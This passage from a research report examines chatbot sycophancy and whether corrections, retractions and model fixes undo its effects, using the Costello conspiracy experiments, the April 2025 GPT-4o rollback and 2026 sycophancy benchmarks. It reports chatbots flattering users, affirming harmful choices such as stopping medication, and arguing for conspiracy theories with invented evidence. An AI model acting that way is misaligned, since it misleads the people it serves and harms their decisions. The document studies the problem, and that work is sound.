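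The students were also new to the task and had no settled opinion of how good they were at it. Chatbot users often already hold the belief when they ask about it, so even a fully effective retraction would only return them to where they started. The students heard the explanation from a researcher as part of the study, whereas a user may never open a company's announcement, or may read it weeks after making a decision.

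These differences suggest that an announcement would remove less than the outcome debriefing did. But there may also be less to remove, because people who expect chatbots to flatter them may discount the praise from the start. A developer could also borrow from the process debriefing by explaining that praise tends to leave an impression even after people learn they had not earned it. It is uncertain whether a written notice would work as well as a discussion with a researcher.

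### When someone argues against the claim

A correction can also address the claim itself and the reasons people heard for it. Costello and colleagues gave this kind of correction to every participant they had misled in their 2026 study of chatbots that promote conspiracy theories. The participants were Americans who were unsure about a theory, having rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The model argued for the theory in a conversation of about five minutes, sometimes with invented evidence, and participants then rated the theory again.

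In the correction, participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of a model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. The table shows the results of the first two experiments in points on the 0–100 scale. The last row comes from a separate group in which the model argued against the theory from the start.

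| | First experiment (1,092 people) | Second experiment (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Separate group: change after the model argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first three rows do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted some of the figures for initial belief.)

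One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government controls people's behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

In a later experiment in the same study, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the correction again reversed the effect. The correction always came from GPT-4o, so it worked even though a different company's model had raised the belief.

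Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the persuasion, because belief ended up below its starting level. The last row of the table makes this less clear. People who had only heard arguments against the theory ended up about 12 or 13 points below their starting level, while those who had been misled and then corrected ended up only 3 to 6 points below. Some of the first conversation's influence may therefore have survived. The comparison is rough, because one model argued against the theory itself and the other only rebutted particular claims. A cleaner test would give the same correction to people who had never heard the false claims.

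Participants did not rate the theory between the written notice and the second conversation, so it is also unclear which of the two lowered their ratings. This matters to developers, who can easily send a notice to every user but cannot make them take part in a rebuttal. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they had just learned that the researchers had deceived them and they could guess what answer was now expected.

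Few people would have looked for a correction on their own. Participants whose model had promoted the theory rated its arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale) and thought it had given them more new information. The two groups considered their models about equally unbiased.

The beliefs in these experiments were only minutes old when the correction came. Debunking dialogues have also weakened conspiracy beliefs that people already held, so older beliefs can still respond to argument. Sycophantic answers are a harder problem because they may contain little that is false. Even among the checkable claims supporting the conspiracy theories, only about a quarter were clearly false in the first two experiments. If a chatbot has left out the other side of the story, a correction has to supply it, but a second model asked whether a manager behaved unfairly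 has no more information about the manager than the first one had.

### How long corrections last

Costello and colleagues did not ask participants about the theory again after the session. If the correction wore off faster than the persuasion, the false belief could return.

Research on political fact-checks shows that corrections can fade quickly. During the 2020 US election, the political scientist Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments with 17,629 people and tested some of them again later. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, 48.9% of the fact-checks' effect on beliefs remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The researchers had originally reported 66% and 50%, which came from an earlier version of the analysis. A coding mistake had also made the effect after more than two weeks look statistically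 significant.

The corrected interval for the later figure runs from −7% to 76%, so the effect could have disappeared or mostly survived. The average also combines very different results across topics. The researchers followed only six fact-checks for more than two weeks. One, about a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents, had lost almost none of its effect. The other five no longer had a detectable effect.

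Someone misled by one chatbot and corrected by another could later believe the false claim more than they did at the start, if the correction fades sufficiently faster than the persuasion. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2. If the two effects fade separately and the correction fades like a political fact-check, 48.9% of the correction, or 9.4 points, would be left after a week. Belief would then be back above its starting level if more than 69% of the original persuasion (9.4 ÷ 13.6) were also left. If both effects faded at the same rate, belief would stay below its starting level.

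However, the correction was a dialogue, and debunking dialogues have had longer-lasting effects than these fact-checks. The dialogue results are a better guide to corrections that answer a person's own reasons, and the fact-check results to short public notices. We can't tell directly from either what happens to a person who has heard both sides from chatbots within 15 minutes.

A fact-check's measured effect can fade even if its readers have not gone back to the false claim, because people who never saw the fact-check may learn the truth elsewhere or forget the claim.

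Correcting a fact may also do little to change how people feel about those involved. The fact-checks changed feelings toward the people and institutions in the claims by an average of 0.80 points (as further corrected in the errata), about a thirteenth of their effect on factual beliefs. The false claims had moved those feelings by only 0.74 points, so there was little to repair. There could be more to repair after a long series of conversations about a partner's faults.

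### What a fix does by itself

When a developer replaces a sycophantic model and does nothing else, its users are in much the same position as Vicente and Matute's participants once they no longer had the AI. The bad advice has stopped, but nobody has told them which earlier answers were wrong or presented the opposing arguments. They may be worse off, because those participants knew the AI was gone, while a chatbot usually keeps its name and appearance when the model behind it changes.

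The new model can correct an old belief only if the user comes back, raises the same subject and gets a noticeably different answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has wrongly affirmed a belief held by 1,000 users. If 70% of them still use it after the fix, 20% of those bring up the subject again, and half of these get an answer that challenges the belief, the fix gives only 70 of the original 1,000 a chance to change their minds.

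Each condition may be hard to meet. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* notes that sycophantic models tend to increase users' trust, preference and dependence. Some people may therefore leave when the flattery stops. Those who stay may see no need to discuss the matter again, since a sycophantic conversation can make people feel they have already talked a problem through. A neutral answer may not be enough either, since in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, only the challenging chatbot left people less certain than the sycophantic one did.

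Some evidence suggests that a better model can help people who return to the subject. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, participants worked with a biased, an accurate and a noisy algorithm in varying order. They overestimated the share of dots moving to the right by 2.7 percentage points while working with the biased algorithm, but by only 1.3 points with the accurate one, not significantly more than their initial 0.6 points. Some had used the biased algorithm first, so its influence probably did not carry over in full. But these participants had to keep doing the same task and saw the accurate answer every time, whereas a user who asked once whether to leave a partner may never ask again.

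Fixing the model stops it from affirming the belief further, which could matter a great deal to someone who asked about it every week. But if that person never discusses the subject with the new model, whatever the old one added to their belief will fade only as fast as if they had stopped asking.

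## How much remained after the GPT-4o update was withdrawn

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer fixing a sycophantic model. The fault lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's initial account of the incident.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company had begun releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The update therefore ran unaltered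 for about three days.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). More worryingly, the chatbot reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop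 flattering users*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

None of OpenAI's checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

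OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Some users may never have learned that the model changed twice within a week.

### No measurement of the people who used it

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any attempt to find out how the update had affected users' beliefs or decisions. A literature search found no follow-up study of these users.

Before the release, OpenAI had compared versions in an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. It might have been able to run something close to a recontact experiment by asking both groups the same questions a few weeks later. But both groups would have used the update after its general release, so the comparison would have shown only the effect of using it for longer.

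The available accounts are anecdotal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of Reddit discussions, quotes a user who was convinced by ChatGPT's flattery that a project would succeed and later felt foolish for trusting it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the effects of ChatGPT's behavior in 2025 lasted a few hours for some users and weeks or months for others. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. But these cases are not limited to the three days in April, so they can't be used to determine how much the update contributed.

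Some people had also become attached to GPT-4o long before the update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about using it for therapy, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

### A two-line estimate

A rough calculation can show which of the missing facts matter most. It needs one line for beliefs, which fade, and another for decisions, which may not:

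Beliefs still shifted at time t = users × share with a relevant conversation × share moved × retention share at t

Decisions still standing = users × share with a relevant conversation × share who acted × share that cannot be undone

A conversation is relevant if the user brought up a belief or plan that the model could wrongly affirm. Both the share moved and the share who acted should include only people who would have responded differently to the version before the update. In the table, "measured" figures describe ChatGPT's users at the time, "borrowed" figures come from other data, and "assumed" figures are guesses.

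| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million (measured) | 500 million (measured) |
| Share with a relevant conversation | 2% (borrowed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Share moved | 1% (assumed) | 10% (borrowed) |
| Retention share after five to ten months | 3% (borrowed) | 25% (borrowed) |
| Share who acted | 1% (borrowed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Share that cannot be undone | 1% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |

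The number of users is a weekly figure, so it is probably somewhat too high for three days. The 2% comes from earlier research, quoted by Dai and colleagues, which found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. This is a share of messages rather than people, and it leaves out messages about business plans and political opinions.

The high case bases the share of people moved on the 10-point difference in reliable individual change from Mahjabin and Baten's experiment on intellectual humility. The low case sets that share close to zero because Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people no more certain than a neutral one did. The retention shares are roughly the two ends of the range for political persuasion by AI.

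The low figure for the share who acted comes from the Claude logs, where 0.018% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. If all of these were among the 2% of conversations that were relevant, they would make up about 1% of that group.

Multiplying the inputs gives these results:

- **Beliefs still shifted, low case:** 500 million × 2% × 1% × 3% = 3,000
- **Beliefs still shifted, high case:** 500 million × 10% × 10% × 25% = 1.25 million
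- **Decisions still standing, low case:** 500 million × 2% × 1% × 1% = 1,000
- **Decisions still standing, high case:** 500 million × 10% × 10% × 10% = 500,000

The high results are more than 400 times the low ones, so the calculation can't establish how much influence remained. It is more useful for comparing beliefs with decisions over time. In the low case, a retention share of about 40% would leave 40,000 shifted beliefs one month after the rollback, along with 1,000 irreversible decisions. After five to ten months, only 3,000 of the shifted beliefs would remain, but the number of irreversible decisions would still be 1,000.

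The belief estimate depends most on the share moved, which differs tenfold between the two cases. The true share could be zero, in which case the retention share would not matter. The retention share has nearly as much effect, differing roughly eightfold. For decisions, the share who acted and the share that cannot be undone matter equally. A developer could look for signs of action in its own logs but would have to ask users whether they had been able to reverse what they did.

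The belief estimate also assumes that people keep all of the change or none of it, so it would undercount people who kept a small part. The decision estimate leaves out choices that people could reverse but never do, such as staying in an expensive fund.

### Repeated exposure before a fix

The calculation gives each affected user only one relevant conversation. If a faulty model stays in use for months, people can have many. Suppose each conversation has the same independent chance p of moving someone who has not yet moved. After n conversations, the share moved would be:

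share moved = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each conversation had a 1% chance of swaying someone, 20 conversations would sway 18% of people, and the low estimate for beliefs would rise from 3,000 to about 55,000. With a 10% chance, they would sway 88%. These figures probably overstate the growth, because someone who ignores flattery once is likely to ignore it again.

A delay in the fix also increases the number of users who will have had a reason to bring up a personal problem or a doubtful idea. Because fading starts after the last conversation, a person who discussed a belief every week until the fix would have had less time to drift back than someone who asked about it once, months earlier.

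### The version that came back

The April update was in use for only three days, which left little time for repeated exposure. But the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also flattered users. After the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of those updates, but OpenAI did not want to lose its improvements in math, science and coding.

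GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, compares the two models' sycophancy. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

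Months after the rollback, GPT-4o still gave sycophantic answers three to four times as often as its successor. The report has no score for the April update, so it doesn't show how much the rollback itself reduced sycophancy. OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept, but it says such changes have less effect than further training.

An estimate of the effect of GPT-4o's sycophancy in general, not just what the update added, would have to cover a period of months. The estimate based on a single conversation would then be too low for regular users.

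### Demands for GPT-4o's return

When GPT-5 became the default, OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users, and many protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or in a similar role, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

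Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit. During the week of GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of the 1,332 complaints they identified involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users as a whole, but the posts show that some users still preferred the old model's manner after it was replaced.

Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports that on October 14 the company announced a new version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told employees that month that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that the accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer that makes its model less agreeable may therefore face commercial pressure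 to reverse part of the fix.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to switch and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". According to the company, their feedback had shaped the personality of newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing access would frustrate some people.

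The #keep4o campaign objected again, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The January announcement did not change outside developers' access, so GPT-4o could still run in other companies' products.

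### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still flatter users. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots in April and May 2026. They used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and looked for four behaviors:

- validating the writer's perspective or behavior
- softening criticism or guidance
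- accepting the writer's description of the situation
- siding with the writer in a moral conflict, whichever side the writer is on

For the last of these, the researchers presented each conflict twice, once from each side, and counted how often the chatbot told both parties they were not at fault. They tested the public websites as well as the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software.

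| Model | Sycophancy rate on the website | Sycophancy rate through the API | Sided with both parties on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% | 20.9% |

The overall rates combine all four behaviors and are probably too high, partly because the AI judge that scored the first three was stricter than people. Among the answers on which two human raters agreed, the raters found softened criticism in 20%, while the AI judge found it in 39%. Some validation is also ordinary politeness. The last column is stronger evidence because it needed no judge and because it is inconsistent to tell both parties to the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

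Testing a fix through an API instead of the website can affect how well it appears to work. A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs. For three of these four models, testing that way would have understated the sycophancy ordinary users saw.

Klem and Peters had no human comparison group, but they cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports another comparison, in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did.

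### How personalization affects a fix

Chatbots increasingly remember facts about their users, which can make them more agreeable. OpenAI said in its May 2025 account that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in 14 models. The researchers gave each model messages from invented users and measured inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

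Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so adding text alone did not explain the increase. Long personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by about 2 points, while a long exchange about math, science and coding slightly lowered it.

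The models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, the average rate was 34% for these users and 14% for the most open ones.

The researchers describe this as a stress test with artificial profiles, so the figures don't show how often real users get such answers. But if real memories have a similar effect, a corrected model may still be more agreeable toward people who confided in the faulty one, because it has more stored information about them. A developer that tests its fix only in conversations without stored memories would miss this.
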